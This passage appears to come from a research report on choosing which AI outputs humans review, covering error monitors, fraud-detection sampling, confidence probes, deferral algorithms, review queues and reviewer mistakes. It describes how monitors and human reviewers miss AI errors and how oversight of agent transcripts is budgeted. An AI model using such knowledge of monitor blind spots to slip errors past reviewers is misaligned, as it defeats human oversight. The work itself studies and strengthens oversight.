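In the earlier example, the monitor flags 1,000 of the day's 10,000 answers. Of the flagged answers, 30% are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The table compares four ways of dividing 200 reviews between the two groups, with random selection inside each group.

| Flagged / unflagged answers reviewed | Wrong answers found | Standard error of the overall error rate |
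|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | 60 | No estimate |
| 100 / 100 | 32 | 1.3 points |
| 53 / 147 (best for measuring) | 19 | 1.2 points |
| About 20 / 180 (uniform draw) | 10 | 1.5 points |

The uniform draw finds the fewest errors and gives a less precise estimate than the even split. It would make sense only if the company distrusted its monitor's flags or wanted the simplest record of how it chose the answers. The split that is best for measuring isn't obviously worth using, since it improves precision by a tenth of a percentage point over the even split but finds 13 fewer errors.

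Reviewing only flagged answers finds 28 more errors than the even split, but the company then can't estimate its overall error rate because it never reviews unflagged answers.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. A flagged answer is 15 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so reviewing it prevents more harm unless errors in unflagged answers are more than 15 times as serious. That could happen if the monitor were good at detecting clumsy wording but bad at detecting wrong doses.

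The table has no column for teaching because two error rates don't determine how much a verdict would teach the monitor. If the monitor already has thousands of verdicts on flagged answers, verdicts on the errors it missed would probably teach it more, but those errors are hard to find.

### A hundred card checks a day

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how people and software divide this work in a real fraud detection system. Automatic rules refuse the most obviously fraudulent payments. A classifier then scores the payments that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, up to 100 a day in the experiments. If a cardholder confirms a fraud, the card is blocked at once, which is too late to refuse the first payment but prevents the next one. The call also produces several labels, because investigators check all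 the card's recent payments.

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested whether investigators should use some of their checks on more informative payments. They used 12 million payments made over 60 days, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Investigators could check 100 of the roughly 200,000 payments made each day.

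The baseline strategy selected the 100 payments with the highest risk scores for checking. The exploratory strategies replaced five of these with random payments, payments with scores near 0.5, a mixture of the two, or payments that looked statistically unusual. Carcillo and colleagues then compared how many of each classifier's 100 top-ranked payments were fraudulent. None of the exploratory strategies beat the baseline, and those using random or unusual payments did significantly worse.

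The scores suggest why choosing cards by uncertainty helped so little. The classifier had learned from equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine examples, so a score of 0.5 did not mean an even chance of fraud. In 15 days of data, only 0.35% of the cards with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 23% of those above 0.95 and 62% of those above 0.99. The cards with an even chance of fraud were therefore near the top of the ranking. Checking the riskiest cards both caught frauds and settled the most uncertain cases, while a check at 0.5 almost always confirmed that a payment was genuine. A company should find out what a score of 0.5 means on its own data before it asks people to review cases with that score.

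The experiment provides less evidence about random checks. Five a day for 60 days is 300 checks, which would be expected to include less than one fraud. The classifier could hardly learn about new kinds of fraud from that, and Carcillo and colleagues point to the rarity of fraud and the small exploration budget. They also argue that choosing every check at random would be impractical in any real system. At these rates, 100 random checks a day would find one fraud every five days on average.

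Labelling 1,000 random unchecked payments as genuine each day did help, raising precision among the top 100 by 5.84%. About two of the 1,000 would actually be fraudulent, but the rest gave the classifier examples of ordinary payments, which checks on the riskiest payments could not provide. The same method would be riskier for the assistant, because about 20 of 1,000 random unflagged answers would be wrong, and labelling them "acceptable" would train the monitor to keep missing such errors.

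### Fast labels and slow labels

A fraud detection system also gets labels from customers, who dispute payments they don't recognise. After a set time, perhaps a month, the system treats every undisputed payment as genuine. These labels arrive later than the investigators' labels, but they cover nearly every payment, while the investigators label only cards that the classifier had already flagged as risky.

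Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that the two sources pose different classification problems. If a single classifier learned from both, the slow labels would outweigh the few fast ones. They therefore trained one classifier on each source and averaged the two fraud probabilities, so a payment needed a high score from both to reach the investigators.

They tested this on more than 75 million payments, and in most experiments the slow labels arrived after one week. The average of the two classifiers produced more precise alerts than one classifier trained on the pooled labels. It also coped better with sudden drift, which they simulated by joining non-consecutive months. After the change, the share of fraudulent cards among those alerted fell by 7.7% for the average and by 12.5% for a classifier that used only slow labels.

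The classifier trained only on investigators' labels gave more precise alerts than either the slow-label classifier or the pooled one, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments. It had learned to tell fraudulent cards from other suspicious-looking cards, which is useful only at the top of the ranking.

When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave each investigated payment a weight inversely related to its chance of selection, the classifier's alerts became less precise. The payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to have been selected, so the weights reduced the influence of the examples most useful for training it. Weighting helped in a control test where they selected payments by size alone. Weights that correct an estimated error rate can therefore make a monitor worse at finding errors, so a company shouldn't use them in training without testing the result.

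The two fraud studies share two authors, so they aren't fully independent. Both are also limited as evidence about AI outputs, because AI companies are less likely than banks to hear about the errors they miss. Cardholders read their statements, so a bank eventually learns of many of the frauds its system missed, even if it investigates only the riskiest cards. Someone who gets a plausible wrong answer from an assistant may never find out. If a company reviews only flagged answers, it gets nothing comparable to the late labels that cardholders give a bank.

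### Finding errors at a fixed budget

Several 2026 studies compare signals for finding the most wrong answers when people can review only a fixed share. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) compared a language model's stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. Wang used about 6,100 calculation questions about company filings. To measure stated confidence, Wang had each model reread its own answer and judge it true or false. Wang called an answer confident if the model gave the same result in all eight repeat attempts.

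The table shows the share of errors caught by reviewing 20% of answers. Random selection would catch 20% in every column.

| Model | All errors, stated confidence | All errors, probe | Confident errors, stated confidence | Confident errors, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

The models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying confident errors in two cases and much worse than chance in the third. These errors made up between 5% and 19% of all answers. The probe did better but still missed at least 60% of them. Across all errors, its advantage was also smaller against a stronger method that combined stated confidence with the probabilities of the words in the answer, and for Llama the two performed equally well.

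In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) ran a similar comparison on school and competition mathematics, reviewing 5% of answers. Their baseline was the probability a model gave to "yes" when judging its own answer. The last column below shows the largest share of errors that reviewing 5% of answers could catch, given the error rate. If half of all answers are wrong, for example, it can't catch more than a tenth of the errors.

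| Model and problems | Stated confidence | Probe | Most that any ranking could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, school | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, competition | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The probe found more errors in all six cases. Some gains were small only because there was little room for improvement. For Llama on competition problems, for example, nearly every answer the probe selected was wrong.

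AUROC, a common measure for comparing rankings, would have hidden part of this result. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the average share of errors caught across all review budgets from 0% to 100%, so an 80% budget counts as much as a 5% one. For Qwen on school problems, the model's stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858) but caught nine percentage points fewer errors at 5% review. By 20% review, the probe no longer had a clear lead there. A company that reviews 2% of its outputs should therefore compare rankings by the share of errors each catches at 2%.

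Changing data is a serious problem for probes. When Wang trained a probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, it usually did worse than the model's own output signals. Gulati and Wunder moved probes between school and competition problems, and the model's stated confidence did better than the transferred probe in five of six cases, although numerical precision and the permitted length of replies also changed. A new model version would presumably cause similar problems because its activations differ from the old one's. The company would need verdicts on the new version to retrain the probe, and in the worked example the first verdicts take five days to arrive. Until then, stated confidence is probably the safer choice.

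A probe also needs direct access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. The tests used only small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a program could grade their answers. Neither study shows how well a probe would rank essays or long pieces of agent work.

### Risk is not review value

Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix it. Gulati and Wunder tried to fix answers automatically by having the model solve a problem five more times and taking the most common answer. When Llama did this on school problems, it corrected 120 wrong answers but made 28 right ones wrong.

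Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, build the chance of a repair into the ranking. They score each answer by

$$\text{review value} = \frac{r \cdot c \cdot h}{q},$$

where $r$ is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how readily a reviewer could repair it, $h$ is the harm it would do and $q$ is the cost of the review. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of overstating how widely a scientific finding applies, and another has a 50% chance of containing a wrong figure from a table. Park and colleagues give the overstatement a repairability of 0.09 and an impact of 2, and the wrong figure a value of 1 for both. At equal cost, the overstatement scores 0.16 and the wrong figure 0.50, so the reviewer should read the less risky answer first.

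The test used 720 artificial answers to questions about finance and science, half of them wrong. With a 20% budget, reviewers could read 144 answers, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong ones had to go unread. The two rankings left nearly the same share of wrong answers unread, 60.5% when ranking by risk and 60.0% when ranking by review value. But reviewers could repair about 102 wrong answers under the review-value ranking, compared with about 43 under the risk ranking. Including those that were read but not repaired, 71.6% of wrong answers remained under the review-value ranking and 88.1% under the risk ranking.

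The result depends heavily on what counts as a repair. The benchmark gave credit only when a fixed rule could recover the right answer, which it never could for overstatements or mismatched conclusions. The review-value ranking also gave those errors low repairability scores, so it avoided cases that could earn no credit. When Park and colleagues weighted the unread errors by each error's impact score, the ranking did worse, leaving 67% of the total against 55%. Its advantage in repairs also disappeared when they raised both components of repairability by 0.2.

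Taking repairability into account in this way makes sense if reviewers can only edit answers. But many reviewers can also withhold an answer, warn the user or stop an agent, and then an error that nobody can repair may be the most important one to catch. $c$ would make more sense as the chance that a review prevents the harm by any means. In the worked example, that chance would fall with each day an answer spent in the queue. The formula is useful for showing what a risk score leaves out, but the evidence so far comes from made-up errors with hand-set values.

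### Testing a new ranking before relying on it

*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) uses some of the review budget to test whether a promising new ranking should replace a working review queue. The task is to find errors made by intrusion detectors, which classify network activity as attacks or ordinary traffic. The existing queue contains the cases where the detector's confidence is lowest, while the new ranking prioritizes predictions that are surprising given the predictions for connected devices.

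1. Fill the review budget with the most uncertain cases.
2. Use the new ranking to propose replacing up to a third of them with cases from outside the queue.
3. Pair each proposed case with one it would replace, and have people review both cases in a few randomly chosen pairs.
4. Count a win for the new ranking if only its case was an error, and a win for the old one if only the other case was.
5. Make the remaining replacements if the results imply at least a 95% chance that they would find more errors. Drop them if that chance is below 5%, and otherwise review more pairs.

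All the test reviews count towards the budget. With 200 reviews, the proposal would cover 66 cases, and the first decision would come after five pairs, or ten reviews.

The table shows the average number of errors corrected on four sets of network data, with a review budget of 10%. Trust Score is an older ranking based on whether an item resembles known examples of its predicted class.

| Data and unfamiliar attack | Uncertainty | PairAudit | Trust Score |
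|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON, XSS | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit beat uncertainty on all four data sets, mainly by finding unfamiliar attacks that the detector had confidently labelled harmless. Trust Score found more errors than PairAudit on two of them but did worse than uncertainty on the others. Tao and Jiang chose these tasks retrospectively, and every run on them accepted the proposed change, so they don't show whether the test can reject a bad change. A separate control on a network of physics researchers shows that it can. Adopting the new ranking there without testing it would have cut corrected errors from 1,120 to 863. PairAudit rejected it after 66 reviews and corrected 1,097.

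Late verdicts slow this test. It relies on the first verdicts arriving while most of the budget is unspent, but in the worked example they would take five days. The company could still run the pairs this week and apply the result to next week's queue, as long as it didn't release a new model in between. It could also test a probe or a review-value score this way, since comparing pairs doesn't depend on where the new ranking comes from. Tao and Jiang assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that every case uses the same amount of the review budget.

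### Keeping a random share

None of these rankings reliably finds every kind of error, which is the main argument for setting aside some reviews for randomly chosen outputs. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who advise developers on evaluating AI products, recommend this in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025). They warn that a classifier favours the kinds of problems it was trained to detect, user complaints miss problems that nobody reports, and an extreme value such as a slow response may have nothing to do with quality. A small random batch can miss rare failures, so they suggest using targeted signals to find those. They advise exploring widely at first and relying more on such signals later, while including some random traces (records of individual runs of the AI system) in every batch.

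The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done something similar on a large scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its two kinds of audit. In most audits, the IRS tries to collect unpaid tax by selecting returns that look likely to contain large errors. It also audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. It uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that selects the risky returns. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid correctly.

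Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of tax audits could both find underpayment and estimate its average, using random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers. Selecting the returns with the highest predicted errors brought in plenty of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of average underpayment. Adding even a little random selection reduced the bias greatly. Their own method removes the bias altogether by choosing risky returns partly at random, but its estimate is noisier.

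1. Predict the value $\hat r$ of auditing each return, and convert it to a weight $e^{\alpha \hat r}$.
2. Sort the returns into groups with similar weights.
3. Draw a group with a probability proportional to its average weight, and then draw a return at random from that group.

The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method favours high-risk answers. Suppose the company applies the method to its flagged and unflagged answers, using their error rates of 30% and 2% as predictions. With $\alpha = 0$, the 200 reviews are split evenly between the two groups. With $\alpha = 5$, about 160 go to flagged answers and 40 to unflagged ones, and with $\alpha = 10$, the split is about 189 to 11. Because every answer keeps a known chance of selection, the usual weights still give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

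According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments just because the labels would be informative, since each such check leaves a riskier payment unexamined. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), a case study with analysts who look for anomalies in emails, suggests that analysts may find uncertain cases frustrating and may be more motivated when they see plenty of real anomalies. The researchers still included a few uncertain and random emails in each round.

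In the example, the company finds an average of 0.28 fewer errors for each review it moves from a flagged answer to a random unflagged one. Moving 40 of the 200 daily reviews lowers the number of errors found from 60 a day to about 49. In return, the company can estimate its overall error rate with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points from one day's reviews, or about 0.4 points from a month's if nothing changes. It also finds about 24 errors a month that its monitor missed, which are probably among the most useful examples for retraining the monitor.

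Whether 11 missed catches a day is too many depends on whether those catches would have prevented any harm. If users act on wrong answers as quickly as supposed above, a verdict after five days would have helped about one user every three days, so the random share does very little harm. If reviewers can stop a coding agent while it is still working, every catch may matter, and the fraud investigators' objection is much stronger. The company could then leave the urgent queue alone and do its random reviews separately, when they won't delay anything.

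A random share is also less useful when there are very few reviews. At Anthropic's pace of about 50 a week, setting aside ten each week would give 520 random reviews in a year. If reviewers found no problems in any of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad transcripts would still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million. For rare and serious misbehaviour, a company with so few reviews would do better to use most of them on flagged cases and to test its monitor with realistic synthetic attacks.

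## Human reviewers as a source of labels

The worked example assumes that every verdict arrives after five days and is correct. Neither assumption is safe. Each answer the company sends to review makes later answers wait longer, and the mix of answers it sends affects how accurately people judge them.

### Each request lengthens the queue

Suppose the reviewers can read 200 answers a day, but the company requests 240 reviews a day because its monitor flags more answers than usual. The queue grows by 40 answers a day. After five days, 200 answers are waiting, which is a full day's work, so a new request takes six days instead of the usual five. After 25 days, the delay has doubled to ten days.

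The delay can also grow without extra requests. If the company keeps requesting 200 reviews a day but switches to harder cases that take 20% longer, the reviewers finish only 167 a day, and the delay again grows by a day every five days.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social network where posts queue for human review. It cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when the company had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer.

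A simple example from the paper shows why sending every post to reviewers fails. One post arrives in each period, reviewers finish one post every two periods on average, and each post attracts readers for a limited time. If the platform sends every post to review, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Eventually posts wait so long that people have stopped reading them, and every review comes too late to matter. If the platform sends slightly fewer than half of the posts, the queue stays manageable and reviewers can correct nearly half of the mistakes.

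The quality of the automated system also affects the queue. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies customer service in which a chatbot tries each request first and people handle the ones it can't resolve. The company decides how much to spend on the chatbot for each request.

Suppose one request arrives per minute and 80% of requests are easy. At full spending, the chatbot resolves 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. A person needs two minutes for an easy request and four for a hard one. This leaves $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.56$ minutes of human work per minute, which one person can manage. At half the spending, the chatbot's success rates halve and the human work rises to 1.48 minutes per minute, so one person's queue grows without limit.

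Montanari and colleagues' policy learns the success rates and working speeds as it goes, and they prove that it keeps the backlog from growing in proportion to time. They tested it only on synthetic data. In their model, the chatbot's failures are visible because an unresolved request goes straight to a person. But a wrong answer from an assistant often looks like a right one, so the company first has to decide which answers to check.

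### Weighing an error against the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents KL-PBD, an algorithm that either releases a language model's answer or sends the question to an expert. It handles each question in five steps.

1. Measure confidence. In the published tests, the model answers the question 20 times. The most common answer becomes the candidate for release, and the number of answers that agree with it sets the confidence level.
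2. Count the questions already waiting for an expert.
3. Estimate how often answers at this confidence level are right, using completed reviews and leaning towards a low figure.
4. Calculate the marginal cost of deferral. This is the cost of the review plus the expected future cost of making the queue longer.
5. Send the question to the expert if the expected cost of a wrong answer is higher than the marginal cost of deferral. Otherwise, release the answer.

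In symbols, KL-PBD defers a question at confidence level $j$ if

$$c_e\,(1 - \underline{h}_j) > M_t(b),$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer, $\underline{h}_j$ is the cautious accuracy estimate, and $M_t(b)$ is the marginal cost of deferral at time $t$ with $b$ questions waiting.

In the main tests, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. One question arrives per round, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in that time. The marginal cost is easiest to work out in the last round, when there are no later questions to consider:

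$$M = 0.25 + \frac{0.03}{0.35}\,(b + 0.65).$$

With an empty queue, this is 0.31, so the best policy defers answers that have less than a 69% chance of being right. With four questions waiting, it rises to 0.65 and the cut-off falls to 35%. With seven waiting, the cut-off falls to 9%. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would therefore go to an expert if the queue were empty, but not if four questions were waiting. The cut-off never exceeds 69% in earlier rounds either.

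### Why the accuracy estimate is cautious

KL-PBD gets selective feedback, with verdicts only on the questions it defers, so an accuracy estimate that is too high can last forever. Suppose answers at one confidence level are right half the time, but the first two that the expert checks are both right, which has a 25% chance. A rule that uses the simple average then estimates 100% accuracy, releases every later answer at that level, and never receives the verdicts that would correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low does less damage, because it sends more answers to review and the new verdicts raise it.

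KL-PBD avoids the trap by using the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the verdicts. With $N$ completed reviews, of which a share $\hat h$ were right, this is the smallest $q$ for which

$$N\left[\hat h \ln\frac{\hat h}{q} + (1-\hat h)\ln\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right] \le \ln T + \ln\ln T,$$

where $T$ is the total number of questions. For $T = 100{,}000$, if 18 of 20 answers were right, the estimate is 34%, although the average is 90%. If 180 of 200 were right, it is 75%. That is above the highest possible cut-off of 69%, so KL-PBD releases all later answers at this level.

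### Tests on school, competition and medical questions

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). Each result is an average over 100 runs of 100,000 questions each. The table shows the loss above that of an ideal policy that knows the accuracy at every confidence level. A figure of 100 means an extra loss equal to that of 100 wrong answers. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious variant.

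| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Simple average | Confidence taken at face value | Queue ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 224 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 7,647 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 7,611 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 4,655 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, competition | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 23,600 |
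| Qwen3-0.6B, medical | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,835 |

Taking the model's confidence at face value beat KL-PBD in two of the six cases, both in mathematics, where agreement between the model's answers predicted accuracy well. This method did badly on the medical questions, where even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 68%.

The simple average was unreliable as well as costly. With a third model on competition problems, its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs with identical settings. The extra cost was higher in runs that sent fewer questions to experts, as expected from the feedback trap.

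Ignoring the queue was usually the most harmful mistake, but this depends on how fast the experts work. When they cleared every request before the next question arrived, knowing the queue's length gave no advantage. When they had only a 20% chance of finishing a review in each round, the methods that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time.

The experts in these tests had far more time than most people who review AI outputs. They could check 35% of questions, compared with 2% in the worked example. If reviewers could check only 2% and the costs stayed the same, the cost of deferring a question would be at least 1.72, which is more than the cost of a wrong answer, so KL-PBD would never send a question for review. A company would need to set a much lower waiting cost, which makes sense because a round would last only nine seconds at 10,000 answers a day.

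### What a new model version would do

KL-PBD assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays fixed. Suppose experts have checked 200 answers at one level and found 180 right, so the algorithm now releases everything at that level. Then a new version of the AI goes live that is right only half the time at that level. The old verdicts still support a cautious estimate of 75%, so the algorithm requests no new ones. This caution only protects against having too few verdicts, so it doesn't help when they are outdated.

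Discarding old verdicts would fix this. If the company calculated the estimate from a sliding window, the estimate would fall as verdicts expired, and reviews would start again. After a planned release, the company could reset every estimate to zero. The reset would produce a surge of requests, so the queue limit would matter most just after a release.

### Learning what to remove and what to review first

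KL-PBD takes the language model as given and doesn't choose the order of reviews. Lykouris and Weng's algorithms decide whether to keep or remove each post when it arrives, whether to send it to a person, and which waiting post the person should read next.

Their basic algorithm, BACID, assumes that the platform knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. It sends a post of type $k$ to review if

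$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the expected loss per period from relying on the better automatic decision, $\ell_k$ is how long the post attracts readers, $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and $\beta$ sets how readily the platform requests reviews. Reviewers then take the oldest post from the type with the most waiting posts, adjusted for how quickly they can review it.

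Suppose there are four types of post and every post has a life of 10,000 periods, which gives $\beta = 0.005$ under the paper's formula. If half of the posts of one type are harmful, $r_k$ is 0.5 and BACID requests reviews as long as no more than 25 are waiting. If 95% of the posts of another type are harmful, removing them all is nearly always right, so $r_k$ is 0.05 and BACID requests a review only if no more than two are waiting.

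When the platform doesn't know how harmful each type is, it can assume that review has the highest value consistent with the data. Lykouris and Weng call this optimism, but it has the same effect as KL-PBD's pessimism about the model, since both lead to more reviews when verdicts are scarce.

They show that this isn't enough when types compete for reviewers. In their example, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts stay relevant 96 times as long. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never reach a video. Without any verdicts on videos, the platform keeps them all.

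The full algorithm, OLBACID, reserves one place at the front of the queue for a post whose type the platform can't yet classify with confidence. The company in the worked example could do the same when its assistant starts to accept photos. Reviewers would then give their first verdicts on photo answers even during a rush of tax questions.

Lykouris and Weng allow the number of posts and reviewers to change over time, which KL-PBD's analysis does not. But both methods assume that the underlying pattern within each type stays fixed, so a new standard for medicine doses would cause errors in both. They also assume that the reviewer is always right.

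### When reviewers miss errors

A reviewer's verdict can be unreliable for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. A reviewer may overlook an error that they would recognise if someone pointed it out. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether something is an error. A reviewer's standard may also shift with the cases they have been seeing.

Human reviewers can miss many errors in AI outputs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific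 faults.

Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Reviewers probably do better when they know what the text should contain. A doctor has this knowledge when checking a note about their own patient, but someone reviewing a stranger's chat about tax law does not.

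A quick read is weak evidence that an answer is complete. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses legal work, argues that people can find an omission only by redoing the task, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. That is too strong as a general rule, since the doctors reviewing patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Missed errors also undermine KL-PBD's cautious estimate. Suppose answers at one confidence level are right 50% of the time and experts miss half of the wrong ones. The answers will appear 75% accurate, and with enough reviews the cautious estimate will rise above 69%. The algorithm will then release all the answers at that level and stop checking them.

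In some methods, a single wrong verdict can cause many later errors that are never sent to a reviewer. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies selective feedback without a queue. Its most cautious algorithm answers a question by itself only if the question lies between earlier ones to which the expert gave the same answer. This algorithm is guaranteed to make no mistakes, provided the expert makes none. Suppose questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the expert has given answer A at 0.1 and 0.4 and answer B at 0.6. If the expert then mistakenly gives A at 0.9, the algorithm will treat almost everything from 0.1 to 0.9 as A and won't ask the expert about it again.

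### Rare errors change the standard

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, and that it has proved hard to reduce.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, even though they knew how common such images were.

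If each reviewer has less than a 50% chance of spotting an error, a majority is less likely to spot it than one reviewer is. If reviewers miss 51.1% of errors and all images are equally difficult, a majority vote of seven would miss about 52.4%. Epping and colleagues found that majority voting also increased the miss rate in the real judgements.

This matters most for random audits, which are otherwise the most trustworthy reviews. Only 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong. If reviewers miss half of the errors in 200 random answers and raise no false alarms, they will find five instead of ten, and the company will estimate an error rate of 2.5%. If the company later adds many flagged answers to the same queue, reviewers will see more errors and may start to catch more of the errors in the random answers too. The estimated error rate would then rise even though the assistant hadn't changed.

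An unbalanced queue can also cause mistakes on the common cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three rules that send a classifier's difficult cases to people. On chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed the condition, the rules sent people 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of those with the condition.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and not smooth. People who saw a very unbalanced set were less accurate on the more common class, whichever it was. The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct judgements after many identical ones, although this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. The students looking for cancerous cells knew the mix in advance, which may be why they made the opposite mistake. In both cases, how people labelled an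 item depended partly on the other items in the queue.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave people feedback on those. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, because the researchers could then use the known images to correct judgements that were systematically too low.

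### Deference to the AI

Reviewers may also trust the AI too much. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, education experts revised scores that the researchers had deliberately set too high or too low. Each expert saw a label attributing the score to a person or an AI. When the label attributed a score that was too harsh to an AI rather than a person, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one. The label made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient.

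A company can hide its monitor's score until the reviewer has given a verdict. Reviewers who see the score first may simply follow it, which would make the monitor look more accurate than it is. The company can't hide the fact that an assistant's answers come from an AI.

It's unclear how much an independent first judgement helps. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that making doctors assess a case independently took longer but did not make their oversight more effective. Warnings may be a quicker remedy. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced the influence of wrong AI recommendations, whether they were false alarms or misses. But the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and professional reviewers already know their job is to find mistakes.

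### Uncertain answers bring disagreement

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, list three assumptions behind most active learning: each item has one true label, the labeller makes no mistakes, and every item costs the same to label. They argue that researchers should separate errors from reasonable differences in judgement, which a second label alone can't do.

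The emergency department notes show how hard the distinction can be. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six doctors had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. Either the doctors made the same slip or many of them thought the item unimportant. The researchers lean towards the second explanation.

Uncertainty sampling makes disagreement more common in the review queue because it keeps selecting answers that split reviewers evenly, as with the contested political questions. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are contested like this, and each reviewer makes mistakes on 2% of the others. If two people read the same 200 random answers, they will disagree on about 17. If an uncertainty rule raises the contested share of those 200 to 60%, they will disagree on about 63.

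Contested answers may also take longer to review. Saketos and colleagues mention this as an extension of their model, in which every review takes the same time on average. If contested answers do take longer, an uncertainty rule would make verdicts slower as well as less reliable.

Reviewers can help separate slips from disagreement by explaining their verdicts and then judging whether each other's explanations are valid. A reviewer who overlooked a wrong figure will probably accept the correction, while two people who disagree about political balance will probably keep disagreeing. When disagreement persists, Gruber and colleagues suggest using a probability as the label. If six of ten reviewers accept an answer, the monitor can be trained on 0.6 instead of whichever verdict arrived first.

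### What it costs to check the reviewers

Second opinions and test cases use up reviews. The table shows the effect of this, assuming the company chooses answers to review at random and 5% of answers are wrong. The standard errors cover only sampling uncertainty, not reviewers' mistakes.

| Use of 200 reviews | Different new answers read | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One review each | 200 | 1.5 points |
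| Ten known test cases, the rest once | 190 | 1.6 points |
| A second review of 20 answers | 180 | 1.6 points |
| Two reviews each | 100 | 2.2 points |
| Two reviews each, and a third after a disagreement | 96 | 2.2 points |

With the uncertainty rule, disagreements would be so common that the last plan would cover only 86 answers.

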